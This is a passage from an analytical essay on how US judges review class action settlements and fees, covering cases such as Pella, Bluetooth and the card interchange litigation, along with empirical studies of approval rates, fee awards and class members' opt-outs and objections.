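The last two make the first harder to fix. With a kicker, cutting the $800,000 fee would only have saved the headset makers money.

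The court sent the Bluetooth case back for the trial judge to work out the lodestar and explain what class members had gained, according to California Attorney's Fees' *In the News*. It did not find the settlement unfair. Critics still thought this modest order went too far. Bloomberg Law Reports' *Did Bluetooth Headsets Further Damage the Class Action Settlement Process* (2011) warned that the new scrutiny might also block deals that pay lawyers more than the class but are neither collusive nor undesirable.

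A settlement that pays class members nothing may still be worth far more than the lawyers' $800,000 fee if it makes a company put a clear warning on a dangerous product. But the signs of a bad settlement are only reasons for a judge to look harder, and lawyers who have won a valuable warning can explain why it is valuable. The extra work seems justified when class members may otherwise have given up their claims for nothing. The objection to that work is stronger in small cases, where an appeal and a second round of briefs might cost more than the class could gain.

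In *Briseño* (2021), the Ninth Circuit extended the three signs to settlements reached after certification. According to Lewis and colleagues, the court found all three in that case, with "the lion's share of the money" going to the lawyers, and reversed the approval. The judges added that they did not want to meddle unnecessarily and that courts have no duty to get the class as much as possible.

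### The dentist and his son-in-law

In 2006 Leonard Saltzman sued the window manufacturer Pella over windows that allegedly let in water and damaged their frames and the surrounding houses. The lead lawyer for the class was his son-in-law, Paul Weiss, and Saltzman's daughter was a partner in the same firm. The settlement gave the lawyers $11 million, and Weiss proposed to allocate 73 percent of it, about $8 million, to their firm. Saltzman stood to get $10,000 for representing the class, plus whatever he could claim for his windows. His family therefore had far more to gain from the fee than he did from the class's recovery.

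The Seventh Circuit threw out the settlement in *Michael Schulz v. Pella Corporation*, usually called *Eubank v. Pella*. The opinion, by Posner (2014), is the fullest account in this case record of how a settlement can go wrong. Weiss, a lawyer for the class, was facing disciplinary charges, and former partners were suing him for allegedly misappropriating their firm's assets. Posner reasoned that Weiss needed a quick deal before the charges cost him his share of the fee, and that Pella would have used this to drive a harder bargain. Pella also agreed to advance $2 million of the fee before anyone notified the class.

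Four other class representatives opposed the settlement. Weiss had them replaced with four people who supported it, and the agreement provided service awards only for representatives in favor, though the trial judge, James Zagel, also gave awards to the opponents. The notice to class members mentioned neither the replacements nor the family tie.

Owners of the windows could file a simple claim for at most $750 per building or seek up to $6,000 in arbitration, where Pella could raise ten categories of defenses. They had to fill out forms of 12 or 13 pages with details such as the "Glass Etch Information" of each window. Some owners could get only a discount on more Pella windows. By February 2013, Pella had received 1,276 claims in response to more than 225,000 notices.

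Whether the $11 million fee looked reasonable depended entirely on which estimate of the class's benefit a judge used.

| Source of the estimate | Value to the class | Fee as share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Accountant hired by class counsel | $90 million | 11% |
| Pella | $22.5 million | 33% |
| Every claim paid at its maximum | $17 million | 39% |
| Posner, assuming half the maximum | $8.5 million | 56% |
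| Claims filed by February 2013, paid in full | under $1.5 million | over 88% |

Judge Zagel accepted the $90 million figure. He approved the settlement before the deadline for filing claims, did not estimate how many people would file, and explained his decision in two two-page orders. Almost 10,900 more claims arrived after his judgment, raising the total to roughly 5 percent of the notices. Posner included these late claims in his $8.5 million figure and still thought it too high.

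The case also shows how little a judge learns when both sides want approval. Saltzman had valued the claims at $50 million if they went to trial. On appeal, he argued that even a complete victory would bring the class nothing. Pella said a trial was worth $14.5 million to the class, yet it had agreed to a settlement it said would cost $33.5 million. Posner concluded that Pella could not expect to pay anything near that, given the obstacles it had put in the way of claimants.

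The court removed Saltzman, Weiss and Weiss's firm, and reinstated the four representatives who had objected. By then the case was almost eight years old and the homeowners had received nothing. Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Eubank v. Pella Corporation* is by a lawyer who worked for the Center for Class Action Fairness and argued the objectors' appeal through a separate private practice. The same small organization had a connection to both *Bluetooth* and *Pella*, which suggests that few people specialize in objecting to settlements. The published record partly reflects which cases they choose.

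### One set of lawyers for two groups of merchants

The Second Circuit threw out the payment card settlement because the same lawyers had represented two groups of merchants with conflicting interests. A judge who checked only the fee would have found little wrong. Class counsel received $544.8 million, which was only 7.5 percent of a cash fund of up to $7.25 billion, at the time the largest ever in an antitrust class action. The two sides had also taken more than 400 depositions, exchanged over 80 million pages of documents and negotiated for years with the help of respected mediators.

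When a customer pays by credit card, the merchant's bank pays an interchange fee to the customer's bank and passes the cost on to the merchant. About 12 million merchants alleged that Visa and Mastercard kept these fees high through their network rules. One rule required merchants who accepted any Visa card to accept all of them, including rewards cards with high fees. Others stopped merchants from charging more to customers who used a costly card.

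The settlement in the Second Circuit case *In re Payment Card Interchange Fee and Merchant Discount Antitrust Litigation* (2016) divided merchants by date. Those that had accepted the cards between January 2004 and November 28, 2012 would share the cash and could opt out. Those that accepted the cards at any time after that, with no end date, would get changes to the rules and could not opt out. Many merchants belonged to both groups, but a shop that had closed in 2010 had an interest only in the cash, and one that opened in 2013 had an interest only in the rules.

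The same lawyers represented both groups, but the trial judge had calculated their fee from the cash alone, so each extra dollar for past merchants raised the fee and better rules for future merchants did not. The appeals court objected that nobody had the job of bargaining for future merchants alone, as in *Amchem*, where the same lawyers had represented both sick and healthy people. The court said expressly that it was not questioning the lawyers' motives.

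The terms suggested the harm this had done. The most valuable change let merchants add a surcharge for card payments, but several states, including New York, California and Texas, banned surcharges. American Express's own rules also kept merchants that took its cards from using the right. The changes would end on July 20, 2021, but the release would not. A shop that opened in 2022 would have given up any claim over the main rules, with no guarantee of anything in return. In a separate opinion, Judge Pierre Leval called the deal "a confiscation."

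Supporters of the deal relied on the mediation, and the trial judge and a magistrate judge had joined some of the talks. The Second Circuit answered that mediators bring together the parties who come to them and cannot make the best case for a group that has no lawyer there. This is persuasive, and it applies to judges too, because a judge who has helped two sides reach a compromise will find it hard to ask later whether another group went unrepresented.

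Later events give a rough check on whether the reversal helped. The cash claims and the rule changes were settled separately. A judge approved the cash deal in 2019, and the Second Circuit upheld it in 2023. In the rule-change case, a judge rejected a $30 billion settlement as too small, and in June 2026 Judge Brian Cogan gave preliminary approval to a revised one valued at $38 billion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Visa, Mastercard US$38 billion swipe fee settlement wins U.S. judge’s approval* (2026). The revised settlement would let merchants refuse premium cards while accepting standard ones, cut interchange fees by 0.1 percentage point for five years, and cap standard consumer rates at 1.25 percent for eight years.

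These terms address the rule about accepting all cards and the level of the fees, both of which the first settlement left alone. In 2016 the appeals court said that changes to both could have given future merchants a real benefit. The gain is modest, since 0.1 points is about 4 percent of the average 2.36 percent fee, and the National Retail Federation still opposes the deal. Ten years of other changes in the industry may also explain part of the gain. But it is hard to believe that future merchants would have done better under the 2012 terms.

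The reversal delayed payment to the merchants who were owed cash. Dautner (2026) reported in *Visa-mastercard payouts inch forward* that by June 30, 2026, more than twelve years after the first approval, the administrator had paid out $418.9 million and $5.17 billion remained in escrow. In about 13,000 cases, several filers were claiming the right to collect for the same business, and the parties had sent more than 40,000 submissions to a special master. Some of that delay would have happened under any settlement of this size, but a reversal can protect one part of a class while harming another.

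### What the trial judges already knew

In each of these four cases, somebody described the problem to the trial judge before final approval, and the judge approved the settlement anyway. Bank of Boston objected to the Alabama notice, a nonprofit opposed the headset deal, four class representatives fought the Pella settlement, and large retailers and trade groups opposed the card settlement. The cases don't fit very well with the theory that nobody argues against the deal at a fairness hearing and that the resulting lack of information is largely to blame for bad settlements.

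Rubenstein's proposal to appoint a lawyer to argue against each settlement would help most in the many cases where no one objects. But the judge in *Pella* ignored nearly all the objections from determined opponents, and a court-appointed lawyer might have fared no better. The cases here are also limited to ones where the objectors lost at first. When a trial judge listens to an objector and the parties fix the deal, there is usually nothing to appeal, so the published record makes judges look less responsive than they probably are.

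### Payments outside the agreement

Some misconduct doesn't appear in the settlement's terms. The law firm Milberg Weiss, once among the most prominent firms bringing class actions for investors, secretly paid kickbacks to its named plaintiffs. If class counsel in the bank example had promised the class representative a tenth of their $3 million fee, that customer would stand to receive $300,000 from the fee and $40 from the class's recovery. Saltzman had the same conflict of interest, but a secret payment is harder for a judge to discover than the fact that his son-in-law was class counsel.

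In a class action against the bank State Street, class counsel did not tell the judge about a referral payment, a share of the fee that goes to a lawyer for bringing in a client. Such a payment doesn't change what the defendant pays, but it can affect the class as well as the lawyers. Judges set fees according to the work and risk involved, so a judge who knew that part of the fee was for neither might award less. In a common fund case, the difference would go to the class.

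The duty to disclose side agreements may not cover such a payment, because lawyers can argue that a referral promise made years earlier isn't part of the settlement. A better protection is to order every firm to declare its fee-sharing agreements, as Judge Alsup did in *Bartz* after a direct question had failed. A judge can give that order at the start of a case, and complying would take honest lawyers almost no effort.

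### Counting what people actually receive

Most of the recent reversals have concerned a simpler problem. Trial judges had compared the lawyers' fee with money that class members could have claimed but didn't. *Drazen v. Pinto* (2024) arose from promotional calls and texts by the web company GoDaddy. Of about 1.237 million class members, 24,059 (1.9 percent) filed claims. GoDaddy owed money only to people who claimed, but the trial judge treated the deal as a common fund and based the fee on the most that GoDaddy could have paid. The Eleventh Circuit threw out both the settlement and the fee.

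The Ninth Circuit took a narrower step in 2025, in a case over a data breach at the restaurant chain California Pizza Kitchen. About 1.8 percent of the class had filed claims, worth around $950,000, and the trial judge had awarded class counsel $800,000. That is 46 percent of the combined total, almost twice the Ninth Circuit's usual starting point of 25 percent. The appeals court reversed only the fee award, holding that judges must work out what a settlement is actually worth before they set the fee. Cutting a fee is quicker than undoing a settlement and delays payments less, but if the settlement has a kicker, the savings go to the defendant instead of the class.

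*Kurtz v. Kimberly-Clark* (2025) requires judges to compare the lawyers' share with the class's, and it looks like the strictest of these decisions. However, the Second Circuit lets judges measure the class's share by the most the defendant might pay, the amount it actually pays, or a prediction of that amount. In *Pella*, the lawyers' share was 11 percent under one estimate and 56 percent under another. The *Kurtz* rule would have required Judge Zagel to make the comparison, but it would not have stopped him from using the wrong estimate. An appeals court could still reverse such a choice, but only if somebody appealed.

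In 2026 the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, also took the stricter approach when it threw out the fees in *Gelis v. BMW*, a class action against the carmaker. Class action lawyers "deserve to be paid", the judges wrote, but "not twice" (Brown, 2026, *Lawyers don't 'deserve to be paid twice'*). The approach has therefore spread beyond the three circuits that Lewis and colleagues reviewed. In each case a trial judge had already given approval, so the class depended on somebody paying for an appeal.

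### Refusals before anyone appealed

Trial judges can also catch these problems themselves, and two did so in autumn 2026. A federal judge in California withheld preliminary approval from a $2.3 million settlement over a cyberattack on OE Federal Credit Union. The judge criticized its "boilerplate language" and said there was too little information to tell whether the deal was good for the class, according to Law360's *OE Fed Credit Union's $2.3M 'Boilerplate' Breach Deal Denied*. Refusing at this stage wastes the least time and money. Nobody had yet written to the credit union's customers, and the lawyers could return with better evidence.

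The other judge told private lawyers in October to do more to justify the $85 million fee they had requested from a $630 million settlement with Google over its Play app store (Bilyk, 2026, *Judge: Private lawyers don’t deserve $85M from states’ Google Play deal*). State governments made that deal, so it differs from an ordinary class settlement, but it also covers absent consumers. The request was 13.5 percent of the total, well below the usual 25. Judge Zagel would probably have found a percentage like that reassuring, since the 12 percent that class counsel claimed in *Pella* also looked moderate.

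## What studies of judges show

Appeals court opinions cover only the settlements that someone appealed. To learn how judges treat the rest, researchers have to read the files of ordinary cases, many of which never produced a published decision, and few have done so. Burbank and Farhang (2021), in *Class Certification in the U.S. Courts of Appeals*, quote two other scholars who thought it "remarkable how few basic facts about class actions we actually know".

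### Four courts in the early 1990s

In 1994 and 1995 the Federal Judicial Center studied class actions for the committee that drafts the federal rules. Its researchers examined every class action that ended between July 1992 and June 1994 in the federal trial courts based in Philadelphia, Miami, Chicago and San Francisco. The parties proposed 126 settlements in certified cases (Willging, Hooper and Niemic, *An Empirical Analysis of Rule 23 to Address the Rulemaking Challenges*, 1996). In each court, judges approved about 90 percent or more without changes. Across the four courts, they approved nine settlements only after requiring changes. In 28 cases the parties filed a settlement before or with the first request to certify the class. Judges approved 24 of these settlements as filed and the other four with changes.

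*Class Action Settlements* (2003), by the consumer group Public Citizen, argued against moving more class actions into federal court and gives exact counts for two of the courts. Judges approved 34 of 38 settlements (89 percent) unchanged in Philadelphia and 26 of 30 (87 percent) in San Francisco. The median fairness hearing lasted 38 minutes in Philadelphia and 40 in San Francisco. These counts probably come from preliminary data that the Center's final report replaced, but the percentages are close to the published figure. Coffee saw the numbers as evidence of "judicial passivity."

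The short hearings are weaker evidence of passivity than they seem, because a judge may have spent days reading the papers beforehand. In a separate study, the Center found that a class action took about eleven times as much of a judge's time as the average civil case. Nobody knows how much of that time went into reviewing the settlement.

Other details in the files are harder to defend. In six cases that judges certified only for settlement, the class got no notice, although Rule 23 required it. One of the six concerned people with wheelchairs or crutches who wanted to attend events at a sports venue. The venue made rather vague promises to accommodate them better, and Willging and colleagues thought class members could have told the judge whether those promises would work. Judges also gave final approval in seven cases whose files contained no sign of either preliminary approval or a fairness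 hearing. None of these cases involved money.

The judges also had little independent help. The parties typically drafted the approval orders that judges signed. Only two of the 126 settlements went to a special master, and neither master had to report on whether the deal was a good one. Class representatives attended 46 percent of hearings in Philadelphia and between 11 and 28 percent elsewhere, though missing transcripts may have lowered the other courts' figures. Class members or others objected to the lawyers' fee in 20 cases, and in 18 of them the judge awarded the full amount requested.

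The longer version of the study, Willging, Hooper and Niemic's *Empirical Study of Class Actions in Four Federal District Courts*, warns against treating these results as national averages. The Center chose the four courts because they had many class actions, and left out mass injury cases like *Amchem*. The study is also three decades old and predates *Amchem*, the 2003 wording of the approval standard and the 2018 criteria.

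### Twenty-one approvals out of twenty-one

The Center returned to the subject after the Class Action Fairness Act of 2005 moved many nationwide class actions into federal court. In *Impact of the Class Action Fairness Act on the Federal Courts* (2008), Lee, Willging and colleagues took a random sample of state-law class actions that had reached federal court in the two years before the Act took effect. Of the 231 that had finished, 21 ended in a class settlement. Judges approved all 21, three of them after changes. The sample was the baseline for a before-and-after comparison, so it does not show the Act's effects.

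The three changes improved settlements in ways that an approval rate does not show. One judge delayed approval and ordered the claims administrator to telephone every class member who had not answered the first notice, then write to them again with the exact amount each would get. Another awarded a fee of 29 percent where the agreement allowed up to 40. The third allowed a $32,000 claim that had arrived a day late, and cut both the fee and the payment to a class representative. Such attention may be practical only in small cases, since a judge could not order a million telephone calls to people owed $40 each. Of the nine classes whose size the researchers could find, five had fewer than 200 members.

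Lee and colleagues caution that 21 settlements may be too few to generalize from. If one settlement in ten deserved rejection, a random sample of that size would include only about two such settlements on average.

- **Judges catch every bad one:** the chance of 21 approvals in a row is 0.90²¹, or about 11 percent.
- **Judges catch half of them:** it is 0.95²¹, or about 34 percent.
- **Judges catch none:** it is 100 percent.

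A court is most likely to approve every settlement if its judges catch no bad ones, but that would not be very surprising even if they caught half of them.

### What lawyers receive

Researchers have learned more about fees than about approvals. Judges approved nearly every settlement in these studies, which leaves little to compare, while fees vary a good deal from case to case.

The broadest fee study is Fitzpatrick's *An Empirical Study of Class Action Settlements and Their Fee Awards* (2010). He tried to collect every class settlement that federal judges approved in 2006 and 2007, and found 688, worth about $33 billion. Judges awarded the lawyers roughly $5 billion of that in fees and expenses, or 15 percent.

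Lawyers' overall share of the settlement money was well below what they got in a typical case. In the 444 settlements where judges set the fee as a percentage and Fitzpatrick could calculate it, awards ranged from 3 to 47 percent, with a median of 25. The overall figure is lower because a few enormous settlements account for much of the money, and lawyers usually take a smaller share of them. In the largest, the $6.6 billion Enron settlement, they received less than 10 percent.

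Fitzpatrick expected that Republican appointees might award lower fees, but he found no link between a judge's party and the fee percentage. Burbank and Farhang found a strong link in appeals court decisions on certification, which determine whether a class action can proceed. Over about the past twenty years, three-judge panels made up entirely of Democratic appointees have allowed class actions to proceed nearly three times as often as all-Republican panels. One possible reason for the difference is that trial judges setting fees have a customary figure to rely on, often 25 percent, while judges deciding certification have no similar guide. Fitzpatrick did not test whether a judge's party affects the approval of settlements.

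Fitzpatrick thought the fees looked modest. Where he could compare the percentage with the lawyers' hours, the average multiplier was 1.65, and only one was above 6. But lawyers report their own hours, and he acknowledged that they may overstate them. He also based his percentages on the money that defendants agreed to pay, so if unclaimed money went back to the defendant, the lawyers' real share was higher than he reported. That problem led the Eleventh Circuit to reverse in *Drazen*. Some of his percentages are too high, because he had to leave out benefits he could not value, such as changes in a company's practices.

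Theodore Eisenberg and Geoffrey Miller compiled a longer series of settlements from published opinions in state and federal courts. By Fitzpatrick's account, it covered 689 settlements from 1993 to 2008, with an average fee of 23 percent and a median of 24. They too found that the percentage falls as settlements grow, and that judges awarded more where they considered a case risky. *A New Look at Judicial Impact*, by Eisenberg, Miller and Perino, found that fees in securities cases, which investors bring, also differed markedly between circuits.

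The Eisenberg and Miller series is skewed toward large cases. Its median federal settlement was $11.7 million, compared with $5.1 million in Fitzpatrick's collection. Judges are presumably more likely to publish an opinion about a big settlement, so a sample of published opinions will include too few of the small consumer cases in which absent class members have the least reason to pay attention.

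### How often judges cut the fee

Court orders show the fees judges awarded, but a researcher also needs the lawyers' requests to know whether judges changed the amounts. For *Is the Price Right?* (2015), Baker, Perino and Silver collected the requests, objections and orders in 431 securities class settlements announced from 2007 to 2012. Securities cases make up about 40 percent of federal class actions and bring in more than 70 percent of the money recovered.

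Judges cut the fee in 62 of the 431 cases, or 14 percent. On average, lawyers received 97 cents of every dollar they requested, and 78 cents in the cases with cuts. In 43 of the 62, nobody had objected to the fee, which is some evidence that judges will act without an opponent. In 25 of the 62, the judge gave no reason for the cut. Where judges granted the full request, many signed a short order that class counsel had drafted, and the three authors found it hard to avoid concluding that those judges had rubber-stamped the fee.

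The most revealing result came from comparing courts. Three districts, based in Manhattan, Los Angeles and San Francisco, handled almost half of the settlements.

| | Three busiest districts | All other districts |
|---|---|---|
| Average fee requested | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Average fee awarded | 21.7% | 25.7% |
| Share of requests that judges cut | 18.7% | 10.4% |

Lawyers in the three busiest districts received about 4.1 percentage points less of the settlement than lawyers elsewhere. Most of that difference, 3.5 points, came from lower fee requests rather than from judges' cuts. Baker and colleagues found that requests in the three districts were still 2.8 points lower after allowing for settlement size, the age of the case and the type of investor leading it. On the average settlement of $52.2 million, that is worth about $1.46 million to the class.

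The researchers suggest that lawyers predict what fee a judge will accept and ask for about that much. In a court with many earlier fee decisions, the acceptable range is narrow and well known, while in a court that rarely sees these cases, lawyers can ask for a fee at the high end. The comparison is not an experiment, and law firms and cases differ between districts in ways the researchers could not fully measure. Still, it is the best evidence in these studies that judges can influence how much lawyers request even if they never reduce a fee.

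The study does not assume that lower fees are better, and it found little evidence that judges' cuts moved fees closer to the right level. It favors having the lead investor and class counsel agree on the fee at the start of the case, before the outcome is known. Where lawyers cited such an agreement, their fee requests were about six points lower, other things being equal. This supports the theory that an attentive client restrains lawyers, at least where the class has one.

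### Crowded courts

Judges have a practical reason to grant a fee request, since refusing one keeps the case open. Helland and Klick (2007), in *The Effect of Judicial Expedience on Attorney Fees in Class Actions*, reasoned that this incentive would be stronger for judges with more cases waiting. They tested this on two sets of class settlements and found that fees were higher in more congested courts.

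This finding and the finding that lawyers got less in the three busiest securities districts can both be true, because the two studies measured different things. Baker and colleagues counted securities settlements, and a judge who sees many of them learns what a normal fee looks like. Helland and Klick measured court congestion. A court can have both experienced judges and long queues, and the experience could lower fees while the queues raise them.

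The link between congestion and higher fees is a correlation, so something else about crowded courts could explain it. For instance, they may be in cities where lawyers charge more. A better test would follow a single court as its workload changes, such as after a judge retires and colleagues take over the open cases. If fees rise during the shortage and fall when a replacement arrives, local lawyers' rates probably don't explain the link.

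Helland and Klick studied fees and did not measure whether crowded courts approve worse settlements. A crowded docket should give judges a stronger incentive to approve a settlement than to approve a fee request, because a judge who cuts the fee can still close the case.

### Starting from someone else's number

A judge reviewing a settlement usually begins with figures that the lawyers have supplied. A starting number can influence a person's later estimates, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich tested for it in federal magistrate judges, who handle much of the work before trial. The judges read about a seriously injured plaintiff and decided how much to award in damages. Some also read that the defendant had asked for dismissal because the claim fell below the minimum amount for a federal court. The injuries were obviously worth far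 more than that, so the request should have made no difference, but the judges who read it awarded less on average.

Judges reviewing settlements encounter many anchors, such as the $90 million estimate in *Pella* and the $750 benchmark in *Bartz*. Most of the fee requests that Baker and colleagues collected clustered at 25, 30 or 33.3 percent. The experiment is also relevant because magistrate judges work on class settlements. In the 1990s study, the San Francisco court referred 14 of its 30 class settlements to magistrate judges, usually to help the parties reach a deal.

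Anchoring may not explain why judges approve so much. The judges in the experiment had to come up with a number from a short description, whereas a judge at a fairness hearing has briefs and earlier cases to consult and decides whether somebody else's number is acceptable. Anchoring could explain why lawyers receive 97 percent of what they request, but they could also have correctly guessed what the judge would allow.

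An experiment on settlement approval itself would be fairly easy to design. Every judge would get the same file for a $20 million settlement, except that class counsel's estimate of the best possible recovery would be $50 million in some copies and $200 million in others. If judges who saw the lower estimate were more willing to approve the deal, the lawyers' choice of benchmark would be influencing their decisions. Some copies could also contain a flaw, such as a term returning unawarded fees to the defendant, to see how many judges noticed it.

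### Reading a high approval rate

A strict judge could approve around 90 percent of settlements if lawyers know what the judge will reject and don't file it. An approval rate that high therefore doesn't prove that judges rubber-stamp settlements, though critics often take it as proof.

Suppose two judges each receive 100 settlements. The lenient judge approves anything, and 20 of the settlements filed in that court are bad. The strict judge would reject bad settlements, so lawyers in that court improve 20 of theirs before filing. Both judges approve all 100, but only the strict judge has protected class members, in 20 of the cases.

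The fee data suggest that lawyers adjust to judges, at least when requesting fees. They probably adjust the settlement terms less. A lawyer who requests too high a fee may lose money permanently, because the judge can award less than a modest request would have brought. A rejected settlement costs the lawyer less, since the parties can usually renegotiate.

In more than two-thirds of the certified cases in the 1990s study, judges had already ruled on a motion to dismiss or for summary judgment, which are requests to end a case without a trial. These rulings probably remove many worthless claims before settlement, but they don't stop class counsel from settling a good claim for too little.

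Eighteen of the cases in the four courts went to trial, and none produced a final judgment for a class, apart from a default judgment that led to a settlement. A judge who knew this might reasonably approve a mediocre settlement, although the cases that reach trial are not representative, because defendants with weak cases have more reason to settle.

The approval rate therefore shows that lawyers usually know what a judge will accept, but it doesn't show how strict judges are. Reversals such as *Pella* suggest that judges sometimes demanded very little, but they can't show how much judges usually demand.

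To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to look at what lawyers file as well as what judges approve.

| What to compare | If judges approve almost anything | If lawyers adjust to strict judges |
|---|---|---|
| First drafts filed before strict and lenient judges in the same courthouse | Similar terms | Better terms for the class before strict judges |
| First drafts before and after an appeals court tightens review | Little change | Better terms, while the approval rate stays high |
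| Settlements already filed when a new judge takes over the case | Rejections stay rare | More rejections if the new judge is stricter |

Comparing judges within the same courthouse is probably the most useful approach. They hear similar cases from many of the same firms, and courts commonly assign new cases at random. Researchers could classify judges as strict based on their rulings in other cases, such as how often they cut fees, and then check whether settlements filed with stricter judges had fewer reversion terms, simpler claim forms or a larger share for the class.

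Recent appeals court decisions make the second comparison possible. The Second Circuit ended the presumption of fairness in 2023, and the Fourth Circuit has made no similar change. If settlements filed in New York improved more after 2023 than those filed in Maryland, stricter review probably helped, even if judges in both places still approved nearly all of them. The settlements in the Center's studies, Fitzpatrick's collection and the securities study all predate the 2018 criteria, so they can't be used to test this effect.

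Any such study would have to collect every version of an agreement as well as the final order. A count of outcomes would record *Bartz* as one approval and miss the improvements the parties made while Judge Alsup withheld approval. It would also miss deals that the parties abandoned after a discouraging first hearing. Most of these documents are in court files, but collecting them is slow. Baker and colleagues often had to request papers from the courts because they were not available online.

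## What class members do and say

Judges usually gauge what a class thinks of a settlement by counting the members who opted out and those who objected, and low numbers count in the settlement's favor. In a 2023 ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan held that the class's reaction supported approval because only 28 members opted out and three objected. Judge Abrams reasoned the same way about the 18 opt-outs from the first *New York Times* settlement, which the Second Circuit later threw out.

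This inference works only if people who dislike a settlement are clearly more likely to respond than people who like it. If nearly everyone stays silent either way, the judge can learn very little from the count.

### How many people leave

The usual figures on opting out come from a 2004 study by Theodore Eisenberg and Geoffrey Miller. According to Bassett's *Class Action Silence* (2014), they found that fewer than 1 percent of class members opt out, with a median of 0.1 percent. At the median rate, about 1,000 people would leave a class of a million. The average in product-liability cases was below 0.1 percent.

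Rates in the cases already described vary enormously.

| Case | At stake per person | Share who opted out | What became of the settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Shutts* (gas royalties) | $100 on average | About 10% | None; members were leaving a lawsuit |
| *Bartz* | About $3,000 a book | 0.07% | Approved |
| *Pella* | Up to $750, or $6,000 in arbitration | 0.05% | Reversed on appeal |
| *New York Times*, first settlement | A few dollars | 0.002% | Reversed on appeal |

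The two settlements that appeals courts threw out had lower opt-out rates than the median case. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but a judge looking to opt-outs for a warning would have found none in either. The rate in *Shutts* was probably high partly because each letter came with a form that owners only had to return. Owners who opted out were also giving up a share in a lawsuit that might win nothing, whereas people who opt out of a settlement give up money already on offer.

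Investors have more reason to opt out, because some have lost millions. The consulting firm Cornerstone Research has a database of 2,061 securities class settlements from 1996 to mid-2022, according to The D&O Diary's *Securities Suit Opt-Outs Increasingly Frequent in Large, Complex Cases* (2023). Cornerstone Research's *Opt-Outs in Securities Class Action Settlements More Likely in Recent Years* reports that at least one investor opted out of about 2.9 percent of the settlements from 1996 through 2005, 5.8 percent from 2006 through 2018, and 11.5 percent from 2019 to mid-2022. These figures count settlements with any opt-outs, so they don't show that a larger share of investors is opting out.

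Opt-outs are especially likely in large and complex cases, according to Cornerstone Research. *Opt-Out Cases in Securities Class Action Settlements* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2016) reports that pension funds, hedge funds and other institutions opt out most often, and that earlier research found the best predictor of opt-outs was the amount recovered per class member.

Opt-outs can be a poor measure of discontent. Class members with large claims opt out because they can sue alone, and large claims tend to come with large recoveries, so a generous settlement could have more opt-outs than a stingy one. But *The Negotiation Class*, an article about class actions whose members include cities and other big organizations, reports that even large claimants do nothing in a surprising number of cases, which then proceed as if every claim were small.

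### What an objection is worth to one person

In *The Significance of Silence*, Leslie (2007) treats class members' lack of response as a collective action problem, in which acting would benefit the whole group but no single member gains enough to pay for it. Leslie adds that short deadlines, late notice and other administrative hurdles limit what class members can do about a settlement.

The customer in the bank example has little incentive to object. If a settlement would pay her $40, and an objection has a 1 percent chance of raising that by half, she gains an average of 20 cents by objecting.

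- **Gain to the customer who objects:** 1% × $20 = 20 cents
- **Gain to all million customers:** 1,000,000 × 20 cents = $200,000

The customer would have to read the notice, work out what is wrong with the settlement and write a letter with specific grounds, all for an expected gain of less than the price of a stamp. If the settlement pays only $8, that gain falls to 4 cents. If a lawyer charged $20,000 to do the work properly, the customers could pay 2 cents each and come out far ahead as a group, but they have no practical way to collect the money.

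Opting out makes even less sense when no lawyer will take the claim, so customers will usually do nothing whether they like the settlement or not. Public Citizen's *Seventh Circuit throws out consumer class-action settlement in a far-ranging opinion* calls it "nonsense" to infer approval from low opt-outs in small-claims cases, though it notes that some courts have accepted the argument.

### How much a judge can learn from silence

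Suppose that 99 percent of class members stay silent when a settlement is good and 98.5 percent stay silent when it is bad. A judge who initially thinks a good settlement and a bad one are equally likely, and then learns that one randomly chosen member stayed silent, should raise their estimate of the probability that the settlement is good from 50 to 50.1 percent.

In principle, a judge could learn much more from the total number of responses. In a class of a million, a good settlement would draw about 10,000 responses and a bad one about 15,000, so the two would be easy to tell apart. But the judge would have to know those normal rates in advance, and the response rate depends on much more than the quality of the settlement. Opt-out rates alone ranged from 0.002 to 10 percent in the cases above. If 12,000 people respond, the settlement could be a good one with a convenient form or a bad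 one with a confusing notice. The count would be more useful if judges could compare it with counts from settlements that had similar payments and notices and were equally easy to respond to.

Bassett divides the path from notice to response into steps and points out that the class loses people at each one. The parties may have no address for a member, the letter may go astray, the member may throw it away as junk mail or fail to understand it, and someone who understands it may still not act. Some invented but plausible numbers show the effect on the bank's million customers:

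1. The letter reaches 850,000 of them, the same share as in *Bartz*.
2. Half open it, which leaves 425,000.
3. Half of those understand it, which leaves about 212,000.
4. Half of those think the settlement is too low, so about 106,000 people are unhappy.
5. One in a thousand of the unhappy people objects.

Half of the customers who understood the settlement opposed it, and most of the class had no opinion. But the judge would receive only 106 objections, about 0.01 percent of the class, and might conclude that the other 99.99 percent approved.

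Better notices would reduce some of these losses, but progress has been slow. Rule 23 has required notices in plain language since 2003, yet Bassett cites a later review of more than 500 notices that still found problems with their wording and design. Even the Federal Judicial Center's model notice for an employment discrimination case, which is meant to be clear, is eight pages long.

The two sides that write the notice also have reasons to want few responses. Class counsel lose fees if many people leave, and the defendant wants to bind as many people as possible. In *Pella*, the notice had 27 sections, with six requirements for opting out and seven for objecting. When Pella argued that few people had objected, Judge Posner answered, "Of course not; it was not intended to." He thought the low opt-out rate was no evidence that the settlement was fair, and noted that a homeowner is unlikely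 to hire a lawyer over a window.

Objecting can be harder than it needs to be in other ways too. In its *Bluetooth* appeal brief, the Center for Class Action Fairness (2010) complained that class members had to mail their objections and opt-outs, although the settlement already had a website and an email address. The Center for Class Action Fairness (2023) stated in a declaration that it objected that year to a settlement that required objectors to list their past objections. Such a list helps the judge identify people who object for a living, but a person with a few dollars at stake also has to work out whether the requirement applies to them.

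The Center's 2010 brief went further and urged the court to infer that most of the class opposed the *Bluetooth* settlement. Judges who infer approval from silence make the same mistake. If a postage requirement discourages people from objecting, a judge has no more reason to assume that silent members oppose the settlement than that they support it.

Bassett also observes that judges treat a lack of opt-outs as approval but usually decline to treat opt-outs as dissatisfaction. This is inconsistent, because if few opt-outs are evidence that a settlement is good, many must be evidence against it. A judge who would disregard a high number shouldn't count a low number in the settlement's favor.

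The content of the objections is much better evidence than their number. In a 1995 case over General Motors pickup trucks, for example, the Third Circuit refused to count the class's reaction in favor of approval because the few people who objected did so "quite vociferously". Isaacson's was the only detailed objection in the *Times* case, and it succeeded on appeal. Silence may mean a little more when class members have large claims and their own lawyers, since they can afford to complain. But as the securities cases show, such people are more likely to leave the class than to stay and object on everyone's behalf.

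### Who objects

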